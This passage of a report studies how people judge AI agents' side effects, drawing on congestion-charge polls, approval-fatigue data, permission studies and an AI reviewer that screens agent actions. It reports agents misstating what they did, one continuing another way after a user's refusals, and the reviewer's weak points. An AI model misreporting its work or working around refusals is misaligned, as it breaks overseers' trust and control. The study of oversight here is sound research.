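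Approvals of legitimate actions also fell, but by much less than approvals of unsafe ones, so people were not just more suspicious of everything. The gap between the two approval rates, which measures how well reviewers told safe actions from unsafe ones, grew from 36.7 points with the short description to 55.0 with the log and 61.7 with the reorganised screen. With the reorganised screen, people also answered more comprehension questions correctly and decided about five seconds faster than with the log, which suggests that they found it easier to work out what the agent was about to do.

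If so, the measurement view explains the last step best. The user's instruction supplied a right answer, and reviewers got closer to it when the screen showed them some of the connections between the facts. Information leakage could have contributed, since placing a sentence directly above the buttons suggests that somebody thought it important. But the reviewers only had to apply another person's instruction, while the team must decide what it minds itself when it reviews its drafts.

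Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. The screen seemed to help most in 12-step workflows, where a log is tedious to read. Reviewers approved 13 of 60 unsafe actions there, compared with 20 of 60 with the log. When the danger depended on a connection across several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either screen. One possible reason is that a single sentence has room for a file's source, but not easily for the fact that the agent had put that source together from another file. These groups are small and overlap.

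## Do people object less once a change has happened?

The reviewers in that experiment judged actions that the agent had not yet taken. A week after the agent acted, some of them might not have minded an action they had refused, and others might have been angry about one they had approved. Experiments on wording can't show which is more common, because both halves of the sample answer at the same time. Polls on public policy offer better evidence, since they sometimes question a population before a change and again after it.

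### Stockholm's congestion charge

In January 2006, Stockholm began charging drivers €1 to €2 each time they crossed the boundary of the inner city on a weekday. The city's mayor had promised no road charges before the 2002 election. But the Green party demanded a trial in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government, and the mayor gave way. The trial ended on 31 July 2006, the city held a referendum in September, and the charge became permanent in August 2007.

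*The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) combines six surveys that used the same question: "How would you vote in a referendum about congestion charges in Stockholm?"

| Survey | Area | Yes | No | Don't know | Yes, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | County | 38% | 50% | 11% | 43% |
| 2005, just before the trial | County | 30% | 59% | 10% | 34% |
| April 2006, during the trial | County | 48% | 43% | 8% | 53% |
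| December 2007 | City | 52% | 28% | 19% | 65% |
| 2010 | City | 50% | 25% | 20% | 67% |
| 2011 | Urban core of the county | 57% | 27% | 15% | 68% |

In the referendum itself, 53% of valid votes in the city were for keeping the charge.

Other accounts give different figures for the period before the trial. Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, report that 40% of people would probably or most likely have voted yes to permanent charges in spring 2004 and spring 2005, and 36% just before the trial began. *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging*, a study of Bergen, Norway, cites an August 2005 survey in which 55% of people in Stockholm county called the charge a bad or very bad idea. A writer can therefore make the opposition look larger by citing 66%, which leaves out the undecided, or smaller by citing 55%. Opinion shifted in favour of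 the charge on both questions, and by April 2006, 53% called it a good or very good idea.

A poll from August 2009 is harder to compare with the rest. The pollsters asked whether the charge should go up, go down or stay as it was, and Börjesson and colleagues count the 74% who didn't want it to go down as supporters. But people who wanted to abolish the charge couldn't say so, and some who disliked it may have been content to leave it unchanged.

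Undecided respondents also affect the results of the later surveys. Between April 2006 and December 2007, support among people with an opinion rose from 53% to 65%. Among all respondents, it rose only from 48% to 52%, and the second survey covered only the city, where support was about 3 points higher than in the county. The "no" share fell by 15 points, and the "don't know" share more than doubled. After the first few months, then, opposition to the charge fell much more than support rose, and many people seem to have stopped caring.

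### Why did opinion turn?

People may have learned that the charge worked. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%, and congestion fell by 30% to 50%. The crowded trains, jammed ring roads and technical breakdowns that many had feared mostly did not happen. This explanation would fit the measurement view, because people could have wanted the same things all along and been wrong about what the charge would do. Experience did have some effect, since districts that saved more time or paid less gave the charge more support in the referendum.

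Eliasson nevertheless argues that learning explains only a minor part of the change. Belief in the charge's benefits rose a little when the trial began, but by 2010 and 2011 it had returned to roughly its 2004 level, while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among drivers who paid often, it rose from 15% to 53%. However, each survey sampled different people, so those who saw no effect in 2011 were not the same people as in 2005. Some of the earlier group may have said the charge had no effect because they hated it. As hostility faded, the group may have come to include more people who had simply not noticed a difference. That would weaken the comparison, though it can't easily explain the rise among frequent payers.

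A second possibility is that people adapted to whatever was in place. The *status quo effect* is the tendency to favour an arrangement because it is the current one. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser demonstrated it in 1988 by asking people how they would invest an inheritance. More people chose an investment if they read that most of the money was already in it.

One cause of this may be *loss aversion*, which means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. Suppose that losses count double, and that a driver pays €2 to save time worth €1.50 to her. (The value of her time is invented.) Before the charge, she compares a loss of 2 × €2 = €4 with a gain of €1.50, and objects. Once she has got used to the charge, abolishing it would give her €2 but cost her 2 × €1.50 = €3, so she objects to that instead. With a charge *C*, time savings worth *T* and losses that count λ times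 as much as gains, a driver switches sides in this way whenever

*C*/λ < *T* < λ*C*

Here, that means any driver who values the saved time at between €1 and €4. Her baseline has changed, but she has learned nothing about traffic and values the time the same as before.

A preference for current arrangements can't fully explain what happened in Stockholm, since support for the congestion charge also fell and then rose among people without cars, who wouldn't have paid it anyway. By the September referendum, the charge had been off for several weeks and traffic had climbed most of the way back, so a strict preference for current arrangements should have favoured the opponents, but the charge won. Perhaps voters still thought of the charge as the current arrangement and were deciding whether to keep it.

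The third explanation is that people were judging a different situation, although the wording of the question was the same. In 2005, a "no" could be a protest against politicians for breaking their promise not to impose the charge. By the end of 2007, the city had voted for the charge, a centre-right government had brought it back, and the revenue was going towards a new bypass. Someone who had objected in 2005 could reasonably accept the charge now that voters had approved it. Newspaper coverage had already become more favourable during the trial, when the share of critical articles fell from 39% to 22% and the share of favourable ones rose from 3% to 42%.

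Eliasson's account draws on the last of these explanations and on the idea that people construct their opinions. He argues that few people have feelings about the efficient use of road space, so they judge a congestion charge by whatever familiar thing it resembles. Opponents called it a toll or a tax, while supporters called it an environmental charge. The debate became a moral one, and support fell most among people who would never have to pay. Later, spending the revenue on roads signalled to motorists that nobody was condemning them for driving, and people came to see the charge as another ordinary traffic rule.

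Asking people directly doesn't settle the matter, because many didn't realize that they had changed. In the 2006 survey, 29% said they had become more positive during that year. A year later, only 13% said so about the same period, although support had risen by 19 points. People also underestimated how much their driving had changed. Their answers implied that they had cut their trips across the boundary by 5% to 10%, but private trips had fallen by about 30%.

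In *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, Hess and Börjesson (2019) used very similar surveys in four cities, two in Sweden, one in Finland and one in France, to ask people how they would vote in a hypothetical referendum. Much the same attitudes helped to explain the answers in all four cities. From this they conclude that support rises after introduction mainly because of *status quo acceptance*, a tendency to support the current situation, rather than because attitudes change, attitudes start to affect votes differently, or the personal costs turn out differently from what people expected.

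Eliasson also describes an earlier comparison that supports the same conclusion. People in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge, felt about one roughly as Stockholmers had before their trial. But the argument is by elimination, because "status quo acceptance" means whatever remains once other causes seem too weak. It could cover loss aversion, fading interest or a wish to think well of something unavoidable. Cities with a charge also differ from those without one in having gone through the process of introducing it.

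### Changes of mind within days

If people grow to like a change because they see its effects, their opinions shouldn't move before there are any effects to see. Kristin Laurin tested this in three field studies published in 2018, by questioning people in the days just before and just after a change took effect. San Franciscans were more favourable to a ban on selling plastic water bottles just after it began. Smokers in Ontario who were asked just after a new law banned smoking in certain places remembered having smoked less there than those asked just before. Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favourably just after his inauguration than just before it.

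Laurin calls this *rationalisation*, meaning that people play up the good side of something they have to live with and play down the bad. In each case people had known for weeks or months that the change was coming, so the news alone can't explain the shift. The bottle ban is the clearest case, because a shift after an inauguration could partly reflect reactions to the speech and the television coverage. The Ontario result is the most troubling for anyone who relies on people's memories, because the smokers' recollections of their own past had shifted in a direction that made the ban easier to accept.

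People may object less even before a change has happened. In an experiment that Eliasson cites, Jens Schade and Markus Baum found that people were more positive about road charges when they believed the charges were certain to come. On this evidence, "The agent will delete 300 old drafts" might meet fewer objections than "The agent would like to delete 300 old drafts", even from people who could still stop it. But support in Stockholm fell as the trial approached and the charge became more certain, so people don't always resign themselves to a change that looks certain.

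Over longer periods, rationalisation and learning are hard to tell apart. Shona Hilton and her colleagues interviewed Scottish bar workers before and after Scotland banned smoking in enclosed public places in 2006. Most supported the ban from the start, and support grew. Many had expected it to hurt trade, but fewer said afterwards that it had. This looks like learning, since bar workers can see how busy their bars are, but those who had come to accept the ban also had a motive to see its harms as small.

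England introduced a 5 pence charge for plastic bags in October 2015. Gregory Thomas and colleagues followed the same shoppers through the change and found that within a month they used fewer bags and supported the charge more. People whose support grew also tended to become more favourable to other charges on plastic waste. Attachment to the status quo alone doesn't predict this wider support, because those other charges didn't exist yet. The shoppers may have discovered that such charges are easy to live with, or started to see themselves as people who approve of them.

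### Bergen, where nothing moved

Bergen has seen both the usual drop in objections after a change and an exception to it. When the city put a ring of toll booths around its centre in 1986, a newspaper poll found 13% of people in favour and 54% against. Within a year, 50% were in favour and 36.5% against. The queues that residents had feared never formed, and residents could see the new roads that the tolls paid for.

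In February 2016, the city raised the toll for a car from 25 to 45 kroner in the rush hour and cut it to 19 kroner at other times. *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging* reports two telephone surveys from before the change and three from after it, with at least 600 people in each. Interviewers said that the city "is going to introduce" the new prices in the earlier surveys and "has introduced" them in the later ones, then asked, "Are you positive or negative to this charging scheme?" Only the tense differed, so this is a better test of timing than most.

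The scheme saved drivers more than 7,000 hours of delay a day. But on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), the average answer was 3.85 before and 3.78 after. The study's standard errors give a 95% interval for the change that runs from a fall of about 0.24 to a rise of about 0.10. The study therefore had enough respondents to detect a large improvement, and if attitudes improved at all, they improved very little.

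This is a problem for the status quo explanation, which ought to apply in Bergen as much as in Stockholm. The researchers suggest that thirty years of argument about tolls had already fixed people's views for or against them. If so, introducing a change wins people over mostly when they haven't yet made up their minds, as the construction view would predict. There is also weak evidence of learning. Support rose somewhat in the northern suburbs, where delays fell most, and dropped in the west, where they fell least, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

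Drivers in Gothenburg, Sweden, began paying a congestion charge in January 2013, and voters later rejected it in a consultative referendum. The result shows that experience of a charge doesn't necessarily produce a majority for it, but it doesn't show whether opposition had grown or shrunk since the charge began.

### New York, where the question changed too

Drivers have had to pay $9 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan at most hours since 5 January 2025. Streetsblog MASS's *Globe/Suffolk Poll Confirms That Fewer Drivers Would Clog City's Roadways* (2026) makes a common comparison between polls taken before and after the toll began. In December 2024, a Siena College poll found 29% of the state's voters in favour and 51% against. By March, Siena found 33% in favour and 40% against, and voters in New York City, who the article says were experiencing the benefits, wanted to keep the toll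 by 42% to 35%. Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2025) similarly compares December with May. Siena College Research Institute's *Hochul With a Big Lead in a Very Early Democratic Primary Look* (2025) also compares results over time, calling the March figure the toll's best in any Siena poll.

The two questions differ too much for such a direct comparison. In December, Siena College Research Institute (2024) reminded voters that Governor Kathy Hochul had put a $15 toll on hold in June and revived it at $9 "after the election", and asked whether they supported her decision. This wording could easily have made her look slippery. The March question, printed in Siena College Research Institute's *Early Look at 2026* (2025), began with Hochul's claim that the toll was working and should stay. It then gave President Trump's claim that it was "nothing more than an unfair tax on working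 commuters", and asked whether the toll should "remain or be eliminated". The March question added arguments, set the governor against a president most city voters disliked, and asked about ending the toll rather than starting it.

Two other polls asked the same people both kinds of question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Mayor Adams' Job Approval Rating Drops to All-Time Low of 20%* (2025) reports one, of 1,260 registered voters in the city. *NY Voters Say Congestion Pricing Has Led to Faster Commutes* (2025), from the Partnership for New York City, a business group that favours the toll, reports the other, which the firm Morning Consult conducted.

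| Poll | Voters | Question | For the toll | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siena, December 2024 | State | Support the decision to start it? | 29% | 51% |
| Siena, December 2024 | City | Support the decision to start it? | 32% | 56% |
| Morning Consult, early February 2025 | State | Support it? | 27% | 47% |
| Morning Consult, early February 2025 | State | Should Trump let it continue? | 59% | — |
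| Quinnipiac, early March 2025 | City | Support it? | 41% | 54% |
| Quinnipiac, early March 2025 | City | Approve of Trump's move to end it? | 49% (disapprove) | 45% (approve) |
| Siena, early March 2025 | State | Keep it or end it? | 33% | 40% |
| NY1, on the same Siena poll | City | Keep it or end it? | 42% | 35% |

In the Morning Consult poll, 59% of the state's voters would have let the toll continue but only 27% supported it, so at least 32% would have kept a toll they didn't support. Some may have accepted it because it was already in place, and others may have thought it was none of Trump's business. Both are sensible reasons to answer the two questions differently, and neither requires anyone to have come to like the toll more.

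The city figures give a rough estimate of how much the question mattered. In Siena's polls, the toll went from 24 points behind to 7 points ahead, a swing of 31 points. Quinnipiac asked about support at almost the same time as Siena's second poll, and the toll was 13 points behind. If Quinnipiac's question is comparable with Siena's first one, about 11 points of the swing came with time and 20 with the switch to "remain or be eliminated". The comparison isn't exact, because Quinnipiac mentioned that the toll was meant to reduce traffic and fund public transport. Siena's December poll also included only about 325 people in the city, so the 11 points could be mostly chance, though chance is less likely to explain the 20.

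Siena repeated its new question word for word, so its polls show the effect of time more clearly. Among the state's voters, opposition to the toll exceeded support by 7 points in March, 2 points in May and 7 points again in June. Support and opposition both rose a little over these months as fewer people placed themselves in the middle.

The toll had benefits that people could notice. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it raised traffic speeds in the zone by 11%, with little effect on spending in shops and restaurants. In the Morning Consult poll, people who drove into the zone at least a few times a week supported the toll by 66% to 32%, although they paid it most often. But this group would have excluded anyone who had stopped driving into the zone because of the toll. Polling people who still use something after a change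 can miss those the change harmed most.

### When objections grow

Everything so far concerns changes that turned out tolerably well. When something goes wrong, two other tendencies can make people object more afterwards than they would have beforehand.

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how it affects judgements of blame. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood. They told others that the city had gone without the precaution and that a flood had followed, then asked whether the city had been negligent. Three quarters of the first group thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense. Most of the second group called the city negligent for going without the precaution, and they gave higher estimates of the flood's probability.

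*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the result adds nothing to what the decision-maker could have known. In a 1988 experiment by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, students read about a doctor who decided to operate on a man with a heart condition. All the students read that 8% of patients died from the operation. Those who read that it had succeeded thought better of the doctor's reasoning than those who read that the man had died. Students whom the researchers asked said that outcomes shouldn't count in such judgements, but they still took them into account.

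If the agent deletes the drafts and someone then needs one, a colleague with hindsight bias will say that anybody could have seen it coming. A colleague with outcome bias may agree that the risk was only 5% and still think the agent decided badly. Some of this is rational if the 5% was the agent's own estimate, because a lost draft is some evidence that the estimate was too low, and the team should trust the next one a little less. The students in the heart case were given the true risk, so the outcome gave them no reason to doubt it.

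Both tendencies can also reduce objections. If nobody ever needs the drafts, the deletion will look obviously safe in retrospect, and people will credit the agent with good judgement when it may just have been lucky. The two tendencies therefore reinforce the status quo effect when things go well and counteract it when they go badly.

Which direction wins should depend largely on how often a side effect does visible harm. Let *p* be the probability of that. Objections will rise on average if

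*p* × (rise after harm) > (1 − *p*) × (fall when there is no harm)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of people would object to the deletion in advance. Afterwards, 25% object if nobody has needed a draft and 90% if somebody has. If there is a 5% chance that somebody needs a draft, the average share who object afterwards is 0.95 × 25% + 0.05 × 90%, or about 28%. It would exceed 40% only if that chance were above about 23%. An engineer who looked only at the average would conclude that people mind deletions less once they have happened, but would be wrong about the most important cases, where somebody needed a draft and objections rose from 40% to 90%.

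The wording of the later question also matters. Most of the polls on road charges were about whether to have the charge, and people can support keeping a charge without forgiving whoever introduced it. Kamin and Rachlinski's second group, and Baron and Hershey's students, were judging a decision. "Should the agent go on clearing out old drafts every month?" resembles the question about a toll, and people who have lived with the routine for a year without trouble will probably say yes. "Should the agent have deleted Maria's draft?" invites blame, especially if Maria is looking for it.

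There is less reason to expect a shift in either direction among people who have firm opinions, as Bergen suggests, or who never learn of the harm. Someone who has always thought an agent shouldn't delete anything will probably still think so afterwards, whether or not anyone misses the drafts. A colleague who can't find an old paragraph and assumes she misfiled it won't object.

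## Asking before, during or after an AI agent acts

If the agent had asked that colleague to approve the deletion, she would at least have had a chance to know about it. But clearing out a shared drive can take hundreds of commands, and if the agent asks about each one, she may approve the deletion without reading the question.

### How current agents ask

Wang, Li and Tian reviewed 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026 for *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Fifteen sent approval requests for individual actions. Sixteen let users set limits in advance, such as which folders the agent could open, and 14 let them write rules for its behaviour. Most products must therefore have combined at least two of these methods. Some coding agents also present a plan for approval before they start.

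An agent can also stop at *checkpoints* during a task so that the user can review the work so far. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) tried out nine agents in *When Should Users Check?* and found that this was rare. Most ran from start to finish, and the few that paused did so because they lacked something like a password, so the user had to review the result at the end.

People don't always use the method the designers had in mind. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 69% said they interrupted or redirected an agent while it worked, 52% checked the result at the end, and 40% let it run with little monitoring. (They could choose more than one answer.)

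The way people supervise an agent also changes with experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong, which can stop a slow mistake but not a deletion that takes half a second.

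### What a 93% approval rate can't show

Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. It calls the result *approval fatigue*, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an approval rate of 97%.

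Other evidence suggests that people tire of being asked. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of practitioners said they had become less careful about requests over time, and only 48% said they read them carefully. One interviewee, short of time, described approving work without reading any of it. Gomes and McPeak, who work on the coding tool Cursor, write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file misuse. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever is inside the script.

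Still, most of what a coding agent does is harmless, and a careful person would approve it. Let *q* be the share of requests that the user would refuse after proper thought. If the user approves a share *g* of the acceptable requests and a share *b* of the unacceptable ones, the overall approval rate is

*A* = (1 − *q*)*g* + *qb*

Suppose that *q*, the share of requests that are unacceptable, is 7%. A perfect reviewer approves every acceptable request and no others, so their approval rate is 93%. Someone who reads nothing and refuses 7% of requests at random has the same approval rate. Out of 1,000 requests, the perfect reviewer stops all 70 unacceptable ones, while the random reviewer stops about five of them.

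To tell these people apart, a researcher has to measure *b*, for example by planting requests that ought to be refused. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew somebody was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

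This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 93%, though the testers were in a test environment and may have assumed that nothing there could be harmed. The drop from 17% to 5% is also less conclusive than it looks, because unless the planted request appeared at a random point, the people who had already answered 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome.

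Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of requests for single actions. People may read plans more closely, and they may also reject a plan because they want to improve it, which is rarely a reason to refuse a single command. Because users are answering different questions in the two cases, the gap between the rates can't be used to measure fatigue.

Planted commands are also limited as a test of objections. Nearly everybody would object to a command that wipes a disk, but people differ over deleting old drafts, and a researcher can't decide for them which answer is wrong. A better test would be to pick some approved actions at random and show them to the same users again, with the consequences spelled out, when they have no work waiting. To avoid hindsight bias, the researcher would have to do this before anyone knew how the actions had turned out. If people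 stood by nearly all their approvals, a high approval rate would mostly reflect agreement.

The survey equation can represent habit as a bias towards yes that grows with each request. An agent that learns from past approvals would then wrongly treat the bias as permission. Salerno and colleagues warn against this, saying that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

A refusal can be just as hard to interpret. One of their interviewees refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. "No" might have meant "don't run this command" or "don't do this at all". If the team refuses to let the agent delete the drafts, it probably also doesn't want the agent to overwrite them with empty files.

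### Deciding in advance or case by case

Phones offer a longer record of what happens when people are asked at different times. Older versions of Android, Google's phone system, required people to accept all of an app's permissions to install it. Later versions ask the first time an app requests a particular kind of data, such as the phone's location, and apply the answer from then on.

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, recorded how apps used such permissions on 36 people's phones, then interviewed the owners. At least 80% wanted to block at least one request, and overall they considered more than a third of the requests invasive. So agreeing at installation didn't mean that people accepted what the apps later did.

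A larger study measured the effect of timing. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, followed 131 people for an average of 32 days. Now and then, the phone told them that an app had just used some data and asked whether they would have allowed it. They would have blocked 60% of these uses. The researchers then worked out how often other ways of asking would have given the result people wanted. Asking at installation matched their answers 25% of the time, and asking on first use matched them 84% of the time. (The first figure is puzzling, since a system that allows everything should match the 40% of uses that people accepted. The researchers presumably calculated it on another basis.)

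Most of the remaining errors came from changes in circumstances. Someone might let a map use their location while they are looking for a street, but not while the phone is in their pocket. When Wijesekera and colleagues trained a program to account for such circumstances, it matched people's answers at least 95% of the time. Another team had discarded cases where someone refused an app a permission and later allowed it, as though one of the answers had to be wrong. Wijesekera's team objected that such changes happen nearly half the time and reflect real differences between situations. Their program's accuracy supports this objection, because nobody could predict random errors so well, and it also supports the view that different questions deserve different answers.

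People mostly say yes to real requests. *Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 people for six weeks, and they accepted 84% of permission requests. By contrast, people in the 2017 field study would have allowed only 40% of the uses they were asked about. Many of those uses happened in the background, where an app has less justification for using the data. Refusing a real request can also stop an app from working, whereas saying you would have refused has no such effect. An agent that asks "Would you have minded?" may therefore get more objections than one that asks "May I?", even from people who feel the same about the action.

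*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest test with AI agents. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven went beyond those tasks, so they were effectively side effects. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the person. Each person in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The table shows the share of requests that people approved for some of the seven extra actions.

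| Extra action | Asked about everything | AI model screened first | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People in the third group saw a request only if their own rule was "ask", so the last column leaves out those who had ruled out an action altogether. That doesn't explain the difference, because when Yan counted every extra action, including those the rules had blocked or allowed automatically, 60% went ahead in the third group and 40% in the first. The result was similar without the members of the third group who were recruited in a later round.

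Fatigue doesn't explain the difference either. People in the first group answered 18 requests each and approved the fewest extra actions, while those in the third answered about 11 and approved the most. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone. Yan's experiment can't show why people who had written rules were more lenient. Writing rules may have made them feel protected, so they examined the requests less closely.

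People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, including 29 of the 35 about deletion, so the rules settled little. They may have thought, reasonably, that their answer depended on what the assistant wanted to delete. If so, an early question could not measure their objection to deletion in general, because they had no settled one. But "ask" postpones the decision to a moment when they may be busy, and people who choose it as the cautious option may not realise how often they will later say yes.

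### Where to put the checkpoints

An agent can ask less often without saving all its questions for the end. Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel and editing an image, to find out how people deal with mistakes. Nearly everyone followed the same sequence. They looked at the result to *confirm* whether it was right. If it wasn't, they read through the steps from the beginning to *diagnose* where it had gone wrong. They *corrected* the agent by telling it what to change, then waited for it to *redo* the work from that step onwards. Of 40 trials, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction.

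The researchers turned this into a model that chooses checkpoints to keep the total expected time as short as possible. Each step has some probability of being right, and an error spoils every step after it. If the user last checked the work at step *i* and will next check it at step *j*, the expected time to finish is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = time to confirm + P(no error) × (time still needed after *j*) + Σ<sub>m</sub> P(first error at step *m*) × (time to diagnose, correct and redo + time still needed from there)

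A program starts from the last step, where the user always checks, and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint from each earlier step.

A simplified version shows what happens as agents improve. Suppose that a task is long and the user checks it every *n* steps. Confirming takes 10 seconds, and each step takes 10 seconds to inspect and 10 seconds to redo. Corrected work is always right. If the first error is at step *m*, the user inspects *m* steps and the agent redoes *n* − *m* + 1, so the repair takes 10(*n* + 1) seconds wherever the error is. With an error rate of *e* per step, the average time spent on checks and repairs is

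[10 + (1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>) × 10(*n* + 1)] / *n* seconds per step

| Error rate per step | Best interval between checks | Time per step at that interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 steps | 6.8 s |
| 1% | 11 steps | 2.1 s |
| 0.1% | 32 steps | 0.6 s |

Each time the error rate falls by a factor of ten, the best interval between checkpoints grows about threefold. The full model gives a similar pattern. In a 16-step task, it places checkpoints at nearly every step if the agent gets 70% of steps right, but only one, at the end, if the agent gets 99% right.

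Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the model's checkpoints and a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

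The simulated agents got 87.5% to 93% of steps right, and six of each person's seven trials contained an error. Agents have improved a lot since researchers chose those figures. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks Anthropic staff gave it doubled between August and December 2025. With an agent that seldom makes mistakes, people would spend time on checkpoints and usually find nothing, so the 13.54% shouldn't be expected to carry over to such agents.

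The experiment also measured errors and time, not objections. The model assumes that a result is clearly right or wrong, that the user notices if it is wrong, and that the agent can redo the work. All three assumptions often fail for side effects. In the earlier trials, one agent chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and people struggled to decide whether that was an error. A deleted draft is worse because the agent can't restore it by redoing the work. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future models could include compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

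In the earlier example of the drafts, rewriting a lost draft that somebody needs takes 40 hours, or 144,000 seconds. If the chance that somebody needs it is 0.1%, the expected loss is 144 seconds. A question takes 10 seconds to answer, so the agent should ask, provided that people pay attention. If they catch a bad deletion 13.6% of the time, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught the dangerous command, the question saves about 20 seconds on average and is still just worth asking. At the 5% rate found late in long sessions, it saves about 7 seconds, which is less than the time it takes to answer. An agent that asks about trivial things can therefore make its important questions useless. A better screen, such as the one Hossain and colleagues tested, would help only the people who read it.

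### Reviews that depend on the agent's report

When people check only at the end, they often rely on the agent's account of what it did, which can be wrong. In the trials with eight people, the most common error was a mismatch between what the agent listed and what it had done. One agent listed a click on 4 July as the start of a trip, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

The final summary can be wrong too. When Zhou and colleagues had an agent fill an online shopping cart with pizza ingredients, it reported adding items that weren't in the cart at the end. A reviewer can find that mistake by checking the cart, but has no reason to look for a side effect that the summary leaves out.

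Deletions are especially easy to miss this way, since the reviewer sees only the files that remain. If the agent reports that it "freed 4 gigabytes", the team may be pleased and never ask how. Many users don't rely on the agent's summary. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63% doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed, 74% looked through the changes themselves, and 58% wanted a permanent log. A log that the agent can't edit would let the team find the deletion even if it isn't in the report, but somebody has to read the log. In the same survey, 42% said they sometimes skipped or only partly read an agent's reasoning because of time, tiredness or too much information.

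### An AI model as the reviewer

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's paid plans have used *auto mode* by default. A separate AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user authorised. In the study with planted commands, it blocked 89% of the commands that the testers had seen, and its performance did not change with session length.

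That result concerns commands that Anthropic chose because they were clearly dangerous. A smaller test in Anthropic's earlier account is closer to real objections, because it used 52 actions that a staff member had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. The reviewing model let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something earlier in the session as consent. For example, a user had told the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) but hadn't said that it could overwrite the project's history.

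The reviewing model doesn't see the agent's messages, partly so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. Anthropic found that the model judged overeager actions less well when those messages were included, and suggests that the agent's framing has less influence on the decision when the record is shorter. Human reviewers could also be protected from the agent's framing if someone else wrote the approval requests.

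The wording of a question can affect an AI model's answer. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave moral dilemmas to several models and to people. Most of the models, unlike the people, tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. A model with that bias might answer "no" to both "Should the agent delete the drafts?" and "Should the agent leave the drafts alone?" The bias seemed to come from the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Those models are now old, and newer ones may not share the bias, but the test would be easy to repeat on any model that approves actions.

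A model can also give different answers to identically worded questions. Yan had a model classify software tools by what they could do, such as delete files or spend money. Over ten attempts, its labels varied for five of the ten tools chosen because they were hard to classify, but for none of the ten clear cases. Repeating a question this way would quickly annoy a person, but an engineer can do it with a model to measure how much its answers vary.

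Even if a model's answers were perfectly consistent, they would not show whether the user objects to a side effect. In Yan's simulated day, the AI model asked the people it worked for to approve all seven extra actions, and they approved 46% of these requests. Some of those approvals may have been careless, but 84% of people let the assistant call the airport and only 36% let it delete the timesheet, which suggests that many were distinguishing welcome side effects from unwelcome ones. A model that blocked everything outside the task would have stopped the phone call as well as the deletion.

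## How the alternatives on offer change what people object to

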